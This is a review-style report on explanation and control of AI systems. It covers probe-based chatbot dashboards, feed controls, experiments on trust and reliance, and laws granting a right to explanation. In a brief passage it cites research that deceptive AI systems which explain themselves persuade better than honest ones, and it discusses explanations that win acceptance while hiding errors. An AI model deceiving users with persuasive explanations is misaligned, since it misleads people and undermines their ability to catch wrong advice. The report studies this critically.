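Altering a model's internal state while it runs is quicker. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a version of the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B that lets users do this through a panel beside the conversation. The panel shows the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status as inferred from the conversation, with a confidence for each. The user can pin any of them to a different value and have the chatbot answer again.

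The displayed values come from linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on the chatbot's internal state x:

p = σ(x · θ)

Here θ is a list of weights learned for one category, such as "older adult". To change the value, the program adds a multiple of a direction v to the internal state, so that x becomes x + Nv. The researchers trained two sets of probes, and the θ of a probe from either set can serve as v. The reading probes used the chatbot's internal state as it was about to complete a sentence about the user's trait, while the control probes used its state at the end of the user's message. The reading probes identified the trait more accurately, but the control probes gave a better v. The table compares the two sets, in per cent. For the first two rows, GPT-4 judged whether the chatbot's answers to 30 questions had changed in the intended way.

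| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes answers: reading probes | 90 | 80 | 87 | 93 |
| Changes answers: control probes | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |
| Identifies the trait: reading probes | 98 | 94 | 96 | 97 |
| Identifies the trait: control probes | 96 | 91 | 93 | 95 |

This is a mild case of the mapping-back problem, because the direction that best describes the chatbot's inference differs from the one that best changes it. A designer who simply made the display editable would therefore get a weaker control.

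The accuracy figures come from conversations written by language models. With 19 real participants, the panel was right 78% of the time after six exchanges, averaged over age, gender and education. Across all exchanges, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The panel could be informative even when it was wrong. When one man asked what to wear to a party, the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the panel showed that the chatbot had classified him as female.

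Edits could have unwelcome side effects. In the researchers' tests, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that there were no direct flights. One participant who asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives got an eight-day one after making the same change. The control therefore changes more than its label implies, since a user who corrects this trait may want cheaper suggestions but surely not false information about flights.

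Participants wanted the controls, rating them 6 out of 7 on average, though most were students or researchers and all had used chatbots before. Five compared the panel favourably with typing a long prompt about themselves. But a man who learns that the chatbot has classified him as female can also correct it by typing that he is male, so the explanation may be useful even without the controls.

### Controls on social feeds

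Social media companies now offer something similar to ordinary users. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a panel called Your Algorithm, which lists the topics behind a user's recommendations and lets the user ask for more or less of each, or type in new ones. It launched in the United States in December 2025 for Reels, Instagram's short videos. By June 2026 it also covered the main feed and the Explore page, and was available worldwide in English. Posts can now carry a label, such as "From Running", that names the interest behind the recommendation and opens the controls. Meta's *User Control* lists a related option called "Dear Algo", as well as custom feeds on Threads, another Meta network.

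A label like this is close to what the woman with the fishing rod needed. It would not tell her that her purchase led to the fishing videos, but if the edit works, she could remove fishing without losing her comedy clips. According to Deseret News (2025), Instagram says that recommendations update in real time, but its announcement contains no measurements. The list of topics is also an AI-generated summary. If the software that ranks videos uses other information, such as how long she watches each one, she could still see fishing videos after removing the topic.

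An outside researcher could test this by taking pairs of accounts with the same viewing history, deleting a topic from one account in each pair, and counting how many videos on that topic each account receives. The researcher should leave some pairs unedited, because identical accounts may get different videos anyway. Counting again after several weeks would show whether the correction fades, as it would have in EluciDebug without the extra imaginary occurrences.

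The same distinction applies to an assistant that keeps notes about its user. If the assistant works only from the notes, deleting a line removes that information. But if the notes summarise old conversations that the assistant can still search, it may draw the same inference again after the user deletes it.

The company's interests may also conflict with the user's. Social Media Today points out that AI recommendations have driven the growth in Reels use, so letting people choose their own topics could reduce viewing. It expects that most people will never open the panel.

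### Control without explanation

Perhaps people need only the ability to correct the system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how well high-school students had done on a mathematics test. Participants knew nine facts about each student and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% when they could change ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

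The amount of control hardly mattered, as long as people had some. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust the forecasts by ten, five or two percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. Participants received no reasons for any forecast.

These results are good evidence that people can value control without an explanation. But the participants were overriding single outputs, which did not change how the model made later forecasts. Even moving every forecast in the right direction by the smallest adjustment, two percentiles, would have reduced the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5. Participants' adjustments often made forecasts worse, but they still benefited from the option because it persuaded more of them to use a model that was better than their own judgement.

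If people are almost as content with a tiny adjustment as with a large one, as the findings suggest, a company could satisfy its users with a control that does very little. The popularity of a panel such as Your Algorithm is therefore poor evidence that it works.

A better argument against explanation is that participants who only labelled messages in Kulesza and colleagues' study still changed the classifier's future behaviour. With enough labels and a full vocabulary, their classifiers were the most accurate in the study. Someone willing to label 182 messages can do without an explanation. The case for explanation is that some people want to correct a particular inference quickly, without affecting the rest.

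### A reason the user can change

A user who wants to correct the system starts from one unwanted output and needs a local explanation that names something she can act on. "You bought a fishing rod" is useful if she can tell the feed to ignore the purchase. "People like you watched this" may be just as faithful, but it gives her nothing to correct. The control for making the correction should appear with the explanation and change the system that produced the output. Because a correction can affect much more than that output, the user should also be able to see what else has changed and undo it.

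Letting users correct a system makes sense when the system exists to serve them. A loan applicant who could edit the lender's formula would set the penalty for late payments to zero, so applicants need a way to contest the decision instead. A patient told that a kidney must be removed may not want to change the system, but may still refuse the operation until someone explains why it is necessary.

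## People may refuse a decision that is not explained

The patient's demand for a reason is an example of what Weld and Bansal call user acceptance. They claim that people are happier with algorithmic decisions, and more likely to accept them, if they come with an explanation. But a person can accept a decision without being happy about it, and experiments on the subject measure at least four different things.

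### Four meanings of acceptance

Satisfaction means liking the explanation or the system. Stated trust is the confidence people report on a questionnaire. Following advice is behaviour, such as taking the recommended drug. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so it is the only one of the four that depends on whether the system is right.

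Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. The table shows how one person might respond to the same advice when it comes with different explanations.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68% | 72% |
| Explanation that only persuades | 68 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 84% | 72% |
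| Explanation that exposes errors | 68 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 70% | 86% |

With the persuasive explanation, the person follows much more of the advice but makes no more correct decisions. A researcher who measured only how often people followed the advice would choose that explanation over the one that exposes errors.

Counting correct decisions can also mislead. If a system's advice is right 80% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow both right and wrong advice ten percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, even though the explanation has not helped them tell good advice from bad. They would be more accurate still if they always followed the advice.

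### Koehler's review

Weld and Bansal support their claim with Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), which reviews experiments in which people explain or imagine a possibility and then become more confident that it is true. In a typical experiment, as described by Hirt, participants explain how a hypothetical outcome might come about and then rate it as more likely than people without that task do. The review is about human judgment, not algorithmic decisions, and the participants produced the explanations themselves, whereas a patient receives one from somebody else.

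Other research partly closes the second gap. According to Tešić and Hahn, studies have consistently found that explaining an event increases people's confidence in it. However, believing that an event happened is very different from agreeing to an operation.

Koehler's account of the cause raises a problem for Weld and Bansal. To explain a claim, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence, so they neglect the alternatives. This can happen even when the claim is false. If the effect carries over to algorithms, explanations will make people accept bad decisions as well as good ones.

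People also often accept unexplained advice. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI fact-checking of health information, cites studies in which people trusted algorithmic recommendations without knowing how the algorithm worked. Dietvorst and colleagues more than doubled the share of people who chose to use a statistical model just by letting them adjust its forecasts.

### Would people give up accuracy for an explanation?

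*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies, with 2,475 participants in total, on how much people care about understanding an AI system's decisions. Representative samples of Americans and Britons rated the importance of this understanding at 3.70 and 3.68 on a scale where 3 meant "moderately important" and 5 "extremely important". In an earlier American sample, the median rating was 5 for a system that reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises pictures. People cared more when the stakes were high or when the system rationed something scarce, such as vaccines.

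The researchers then asked 1,344 Americans to choose a point on a slider between a system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, the participants leaned towards accuracy. They leaned slightly further when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made explanations seem more important.

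The preference was modest, with the average answer only about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference. The slider also biased answers towards accuracy, because a system that is not at all accurate is useless however well someone can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of accuracy, which mentioned mistakes, may have had a similar effect. Asking people to choose between an unexplained system that is right 90% of the time and an explained one that is right 85% of the time would be more informative.

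People who had more time to think gave a more varied answer. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare but valued explainability as much or more in other settings. One of their reasons was that an explanation gives people a chance to improve their prospects, which makes sense when they can apply again.

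These studies are evidence that people want explanations, but weaker evidence that people would refuse an unexplained decision, because none of the participants faced a real decision they could refuse.

### A disappointing grade

Students who receive a lower grade than they expected have more at stake. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 people whose essays for an online course were graded by other students. Software adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient and inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned the learners to three groups. The first saw only a grade, the second also read a short paragraph about the adjustment, and the third read the same paragraph and saw every individual grade and how the software had changed it.

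Learners then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate they found it, and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted learners as disappointed if they had graded their own essay more than two points above the final grade.

| Disclosure | Disappointed learners | Other learners |
|---|---|---|
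| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disclosure had no significant effect on trust overall. But among disappointed learners, the paragraph seemed to restore trust, and the extra detail seemed to remove it again. Kizilcec interprets this to mean that people can accept a bad outcome if they consider the procedure fair. The individual grades may have confused the learners or drawn their attention back to the outcome.

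With about 17 learners per cell, these averages are imprecise. The study compared grades with the learners' own estimates rather than an instructor's, so it can't show whether the restored trust was deserved. Few learners could have assessed the paragraph's mention of an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", so some may have responded to how rigorous it sounded. Among the disappointed learners, those with the most evidence about their grade trusted it least, so someone who judged explanations by trust would conclude that they should have seen less of it.

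*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) also found that more explanation can be worse. Full explanations of the behaviour of BDI agents, which are programs that choose actions by reasoning from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, lowered trust compared with no explanation. The system was trustworthy, so participants were wrong to trust it less. Contrastive explanations, which give the reason the agent did one thing rather than a particular alternative, produced more trust than full ones, although participants did not consistently prefer them. The paper suggests that the full explanations may have been too long or complex, and that a contrastive explanation may disappoint people who never had in mind the alternative it addresses.

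### Explanations that contain no information

People may accept a decision because it comes with an explanation, even if the explanation tells them nothing. Psychologists call such an explanation placebic. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she gave the placebic explanation that she had to make copies.

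Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested this with a simulated diet app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who got no explanation chose it. Four of the ten who were told that the recommendation was best because the algorithm had calculated it chose the salad, as did four of the ten who were given real reasons about calories and nutrients. Trust ratings were mostly higher in both groups that got explanations.

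The sample is very small. If explanations made no difference and four of the 20 people in the first two groups liked the idea of salad, random assignment would put all four in the same group about 9% of the time. All the participants had a background in information technology, and they had nothing to lose from a poor lunch.

Larger studies do not show that people are pleased by just any explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the best ages for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security pensions. After each of ten practice cases, participants saw the correct answer, and two of the three groups also saw an explanation. A useful explanation might say that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments, while an empty one might say that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. All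 participants then did ten more cases without help.

| Explanation in practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People given useful explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people given empty ones. Yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that explained the answers, and people's satisfaction with it was unrelated to how well they did. Empty explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did, though the researchers had predicted they would. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the same team's study of chess puzzles, found the same pattern. A satisfaction survey would therefore not have helped anyone choose between a good explanation and an empty one.

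Explanations can also make some people less likely to agree with an AI system. In *The Drawback of Insight* (2024), Pias, Akter and colleagues showed 225 people blurred photographs with labels from a simulated AI classifier. Some saw only "This is a trophy". Others also saw a reason, either that it looked like a trophy or that it had a gold-coloured cup and a white square base. People who were prone to anxiety or uncomfortable with technology agreed more with labels that had no explanation. Pias and colleagues conclude that designers should not give such users explanations. But one label in five was wrong, and the paper does not report agreement with correct and wrong labels separately. The advice is sound only if the extra agreement was mostly with correct labels.

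In at least one study, the content of the explanation clearly affected whether people accepted the system's answers. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) gave people equally accurate answers about what was happening in videos, with accurate explanations, inaccurate explanations or none. People agreed with the system most when the explanations were accurate and least when they were inaccurate. Those given inaccurate explanations noticed the problem, which led them to reject answers that were as likely to be right as those the other groups received.

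### Right advice and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) is the most direct test of appropriate reliance. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal, Wu, Weld and colleagues noticed that the AI system in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87% of the time. Any explanation that made people follow the system more often would have raised their score.

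The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the system's answer and its confidence, and others saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words chosen by LIME, and for the logic questions it was a short argument written by one of the researchers. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and paid them for correct answers.

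On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the system was right 84% of the time. People who saw the system's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words supporting its answer highlighted were right 88% of the time. On none of the three tasks did people do significantly better with explanations than with the system's answer and confidence alone.

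This was partly because the system's confidence was already so useful. Seven of its eight errors on the 50 beer reviews were in the 25 where it was less confident. Someone who followed it on the other 25 would get 24 right. If they judged the less certain 25 on their own with 82% accuracy, they would get 20.5 of those right, for a total of 44.5 out of 50, or 89%.

The results looked different when Bansal and colleagues separated right advice from wrong. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people given explanations did about 5% better when the system was wrong, although according to the paper's summary, explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct. Most of the system's errors on books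 were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to be wary of it.

Participants valued the explanations anyway. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the best-written explanations said the system's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The gap was 16 percentage points on book reviews and 18 on logic questions, though the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on either.

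### Persuading or informing

An explanation can thus lead people to accept decisions without making them better at recognising bad ones. A company that tests many explanations and keeps the one that most often gets users to follow the system's decisions may unintentionally choose the one that best hides errors.

Sometimes the explainer and the listener want different things. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) gives the example of apps that tell people whether to see a doctor. The explanation is meant to make users trust the app enough to follow its instructions, which reduces the burden on the health system, but users want to know what is causing their symptoms. In the extreme case, the explainer wants to deceive, and *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that a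 deceptive system that explains itself can be more persuasive than an honest one.

Weld and Bansal recognize this problem, citing the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's finding that people prefer a simple explanation to one with several parts, even when the simple one is less probable. They ask, but do not answer, whether explanation systems should exploit such weaknesses or protect people from them. Their case for user acceptance needs an answer, because exploiting the weaknesses would probably increase acceptance.

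### Making advice cheaper to check

One answer is to design explanations that help people check the advice. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether either side can leave a long contract with 30 days' notice, and the answer is yes. Such answers are wrong one time in ten, and acting on a wrong one wastes an hour, so checking saves 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, before counting the time it takes. If checking means reading the whole contract for half an hour, a sensible person will trust the answer and occasionally lose an hour. If the assistant cites the relevant clause, checking takes two minutes and is worth doing.

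In general, checking pays if

q × L > c

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the loss from following wrong advice, and c is the cost of a check that would catch the error. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it lowers c enough to change the answer. An empty explanation leaves c where it was, and a merely persuasive one may lower the reader's estimate of q.

This may be why the explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested helped so little. People took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighted words could save them little effort. For the logic questions, finding the flaw in an argument for the wrong answer takes much the same reasoning as answering the question. The study did not vary how much effort checking took, so this remains a conjecture.

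The explanation also has to point to evidence that could count against the advice. In a pilot study, some people stopped at a highlighted positive sentence and missed a review's negative ending. Highlighting the words for both answers reduced this over-reliance. In the main study, some participants always saw an explanation for both answers, and others saw both only when the system was unsure. In those uncertain cases, the second group agreed with the system less often than people who saw an explanation only for its answer. Neither design made people significantly more accurate than showing them only the system's confidence, perhaps because someone who doubts the system still has to find the right answer. The contract presents a similar problem, since the clause may be where the assistant says it is but be overridden by another clause.

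### Reasons people are owed

One could also reject acceptance as the goal of explanation. On this view, a surgeon owes a patient a reason for a decision about their kidney because it is their kidney, whether or not the reason changes anyone's mind. A placebic explanation, which contains no real reason, may satisfy the patient but does not meet that obligation.

This argument is moral, so evidence about whether explanations raise trust or satisfy users would not count for or against it. It also implies that a good explanation will sometimes reduce acceptance. If a hospital's system recommended the operation because it had mixed up two patients' scans, a faithful explanation ought to make the patient refuse.

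Weld and Bansal remark that patients ask why even if they don't fully understand the answer. The explanation they are owed can still be useful, because they can repeat it to someone who is able to judge it. A patient told that "the tumour is too close to the artery for a partial removal" can ask another surgeon whether that is right. If the patient is told only that "the algorithm recommends it", the second surgeon has no stated medical reason to assess.

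### A brief reason and a test for it

People who have to accept or refuse a single decision need a short, local explanation. It should give the main reason for the decision over the alternative they have in mind, such as why a kidney should be removed rather than treated with drugs, and show where they or an adviser could check that reason. Simple explanations persuade people even when they are less likely to be true, so a short explanation is not necessarily a good one.

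To test such an explanation, researchers must include some wrong decisions and record how often people follow the right and wrong ones. In the table of 100 cases, the person with no explanation follows 75% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, a gap of 35 points. The persuasive explanation narrows the gap to 5 points, and the one that exposes errors widens it to 75. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, so that researchers can tell whether the content caused the effect.

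Someone who has been refused a loan has no advice to follow or override, so this test does not apply. The relevant questions are whether the applicant can correctly say what decided the case and whether anyone has a duty to tell them.

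## The law may require an explanation

The law in both the European Union and the United States gives rejected loan applicants a right to be told why. Weld and Bansal therefore count the law among the reasons for making AI systems intelligible. But what the law requires depends on who receives the explanation, and some of its requirements can be met without anyone understanding the model.

An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why and whether to contest the decision. A deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system, often one built by another company) needs documentation so that its staff know how to interpret the system's outputs and when to override them. A regulator needs access to records, and sometimes to the system itself, to check whether the organisation obeys the law. A court that must decide who pays for a harm needs evidence of what caused it. A lender could satisfy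 a regulator with source code and thousands of test results that would be useless to the applicant.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), people who face such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing for them.

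Neither article contains the word "explanation". The word appears in the preamble, where recital 71 lists a right to an explanation among the safeguards for automated decisions. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not create rights by themselves.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the regulation would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied a year later that it would not. They noted that lawmakers mentioned explanation in the recital but left it out of the safeguards in Article 22. Articles 13 and 14 also require organisations to provide "meaningful information" around the time they obtain the data, usually before any decision exists. Wachter and her colleagues argued that it would be odd if the same words in Article 15 meant the reasons for a particular decision. They read the article as requiring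 only a general description of how the system works. The dispute was largely about whether people could demand a local explanation or only a rough global one.

### The refused phone contract

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how it had assessed her, the company gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, so it could hardly explain the refusal.

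An Austrian court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK should receive at least her own data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reasoned mainly from the article's purpose, which is to help people exercise their right to contest an automated decision. They cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if the system is complex.

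A complex formula on its own does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to Weld and Bansal's definition of intelligibility. It also resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and Mittelstadt recommended with Chris Russell in 2017, after denying that the GDPR required explanations. A counterfactual explanation such as "you would have got the loan with an income of €45,000" discloses very little else about the model.

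A list of the data used is probably not enough. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release about the judgment, the person must be able to understand which data the organisation used and how.

A company also cannot refuse to give an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

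The judgment requires a faithful explanation but gives the applicant limited ways to check it. If the operator acted on a different assessment from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference. But the court did not adopt the expert's list, and disputes about other people's data go to an authority or a court. An applicant who suspects an explanation is false may have to persuade one of them to investigate.

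### Decisions with a human in the loop

The GDPR's right is strongest for decisions that fall under Article 22. A lender might try to avoid that article by buying a score from another company and having an employee approve every refusal. The CJEU limited this strategy in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. As Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts, the court treats the score itself as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A lender whose staff actually weigh the score against other evidence may still fall outside the article.

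The EU's new consumer credit directive fills part of this gap. National laws implementing it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. They must let borrowers ask for a clear explanation and a human review whenever assessing their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee made the final decision.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a right not to face fully automated decisions into a list of conditions under which they are lawful. An automated decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. It would leave Article 15(1)(h) in place, so people in CK's position could still demand an explanation.

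### The AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places most of its duties on the companies that build and use AI systems. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, such a system must be transparent enough for those who deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy and known risks, and any ability it has to provide information that explains its output. Under Article 14, the system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

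These two articles give nothing directly to the person affected by a decision, but Article 86 gives that person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must provide them if it based the decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 can apply even if a human made the decision, so it covers some cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

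The EU has since postponed many of the Act's duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

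The effect on Article 86 is less certain. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so its original starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But it gives rights only to people affected by high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is postponed. The right therefore probably has no practical effect until December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk before then. A court could disagree, since Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses in Annex III, which exists whether or not Article 6 applies yet. Until a court decides, a refused borrower is safer relying on the GDPR and the credit directive.

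### American notices of refusal

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require specific reasons for any adverse action, such as rejecting an application or closing an account. A lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, so it may not just tick the nearest item on a sample form. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The official commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if it was a reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

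The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A second circular, 2023-03, covered the proper use of the sample forms.

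The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". It also said that its guidance had in many instances conflicted with the statutes, but it did not say this about either AI circular specifically.

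The withdrawal did not change the statute, the regulation or the official commentary, and the 2022 circular relied heavily on all three. The agency amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026), the amendments concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes. Lenders must therefore still give specific and accurate reasons, whatever technology they use.

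The agency, however, said in the Federal Register notice that it was reducing its own enforcement to what the statutes require. Refused applicants can sue lenders directly under ECOA, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) points out, but few are likely to do so over an unhelpful letter.

### State laws in Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of their systems every year, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law in May 2026, and it covers consequential decisions from 1 January 2027 (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026).

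The new law focuses on individual decisions. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The person can also correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and may not defer to the system. The right to correct data does not cover scores or predictions, so a borrower could correct a false record of late payments but not a score she thought was too low.

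Colorado's draft rules from August 2026 were stricter about the explanation itself. A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse outcome would not comply, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026). The withdrawn federal circular took a similar position.

Colorado adopted final rules in November 2026, but they still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication before taking effect. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, and that the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. Holland & Knight (2026) list accommodations for creditors among the law's changes, so lenders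 may face somewhat different duties from employers.

California's privacy agency has adopted rules on automated decisions about matters such as lending, housing and jobs. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. On request, a business must tell a consumer why it used the technology, how the technology's logic worked, and what the outcome was. The rules cover only technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The state privacy law behind the rules also exempts personal information covered by the main federal financial privacy law, so many borrowers will have to rely on the federal notice.

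### South Korea and Quebec

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that provide high-impact AI, such as systems for screening loans, must plan for and provide explanations of a system's final result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of its training data, as far as is technically feasible. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Since 2024, the country's privacy law has also let people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

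Quebec has had such a duty since September 2023. A business that makes a fully automated decision about a person must tell them, if they ask, which personal information it used and the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision.

South Korea's exception for technical feasibility removes much of the pressure to choose an intelligible model, because a lender there could argue that nobody can explain its neural network. The CJEU rejected complexity as an excuse, and Regulation B contains no exception for it, so a lender in the EU or the United States that chooses an opaque model is still responsible for explaining it.

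### One refused loan under two legal systems

The lender's formula from the start of the report shows what a borrower would receive. The formula was

score = 40 + 2 × income − 3 × late payments

with income in thousands. Suppose the lender approves scores of 100 or more. A woman with an income of 30 and four late payments scores 40 + 60 − 12 = 88, and the software refuses her loan without human involvement.

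In the EU, she can ask the lender to explain its decision. The lender could write that it used her income and her record of late payments, and that she would have got the loan with an income of €36,000 or with no late payments. Either change would have raised her score to exactly 100. The lender could probably add the formula, which is simple enough for her to use, but a formula with hundreds of terms would not count as an explanation.

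In the United States, the lender could write that the principal reasons were her income and her number of late payments. If it relied on a credit report, another federal law would require it to disclose certain information about her credit score.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| How she gets the reasons | She asks for them | The lender sends them or tells her how to get them |
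| Usual deadline | One month after her request | 30 days after a completed application |
| Content | The data used and how they led to the refusal | The specific principal reasons |
| What would have changed the result | One acceptable way to explain | Not required |
| Human review | Yes, on request | No general federal right |

Her European letter is more useful for planning because it shows how far she was from approval. She usually has to do less to get the American letter, and it would alert her if the lender had wrongly recorded late payments. According to the CFPB circular, one purpose of the notice requirement was to give people the chance to correct such mistakes.

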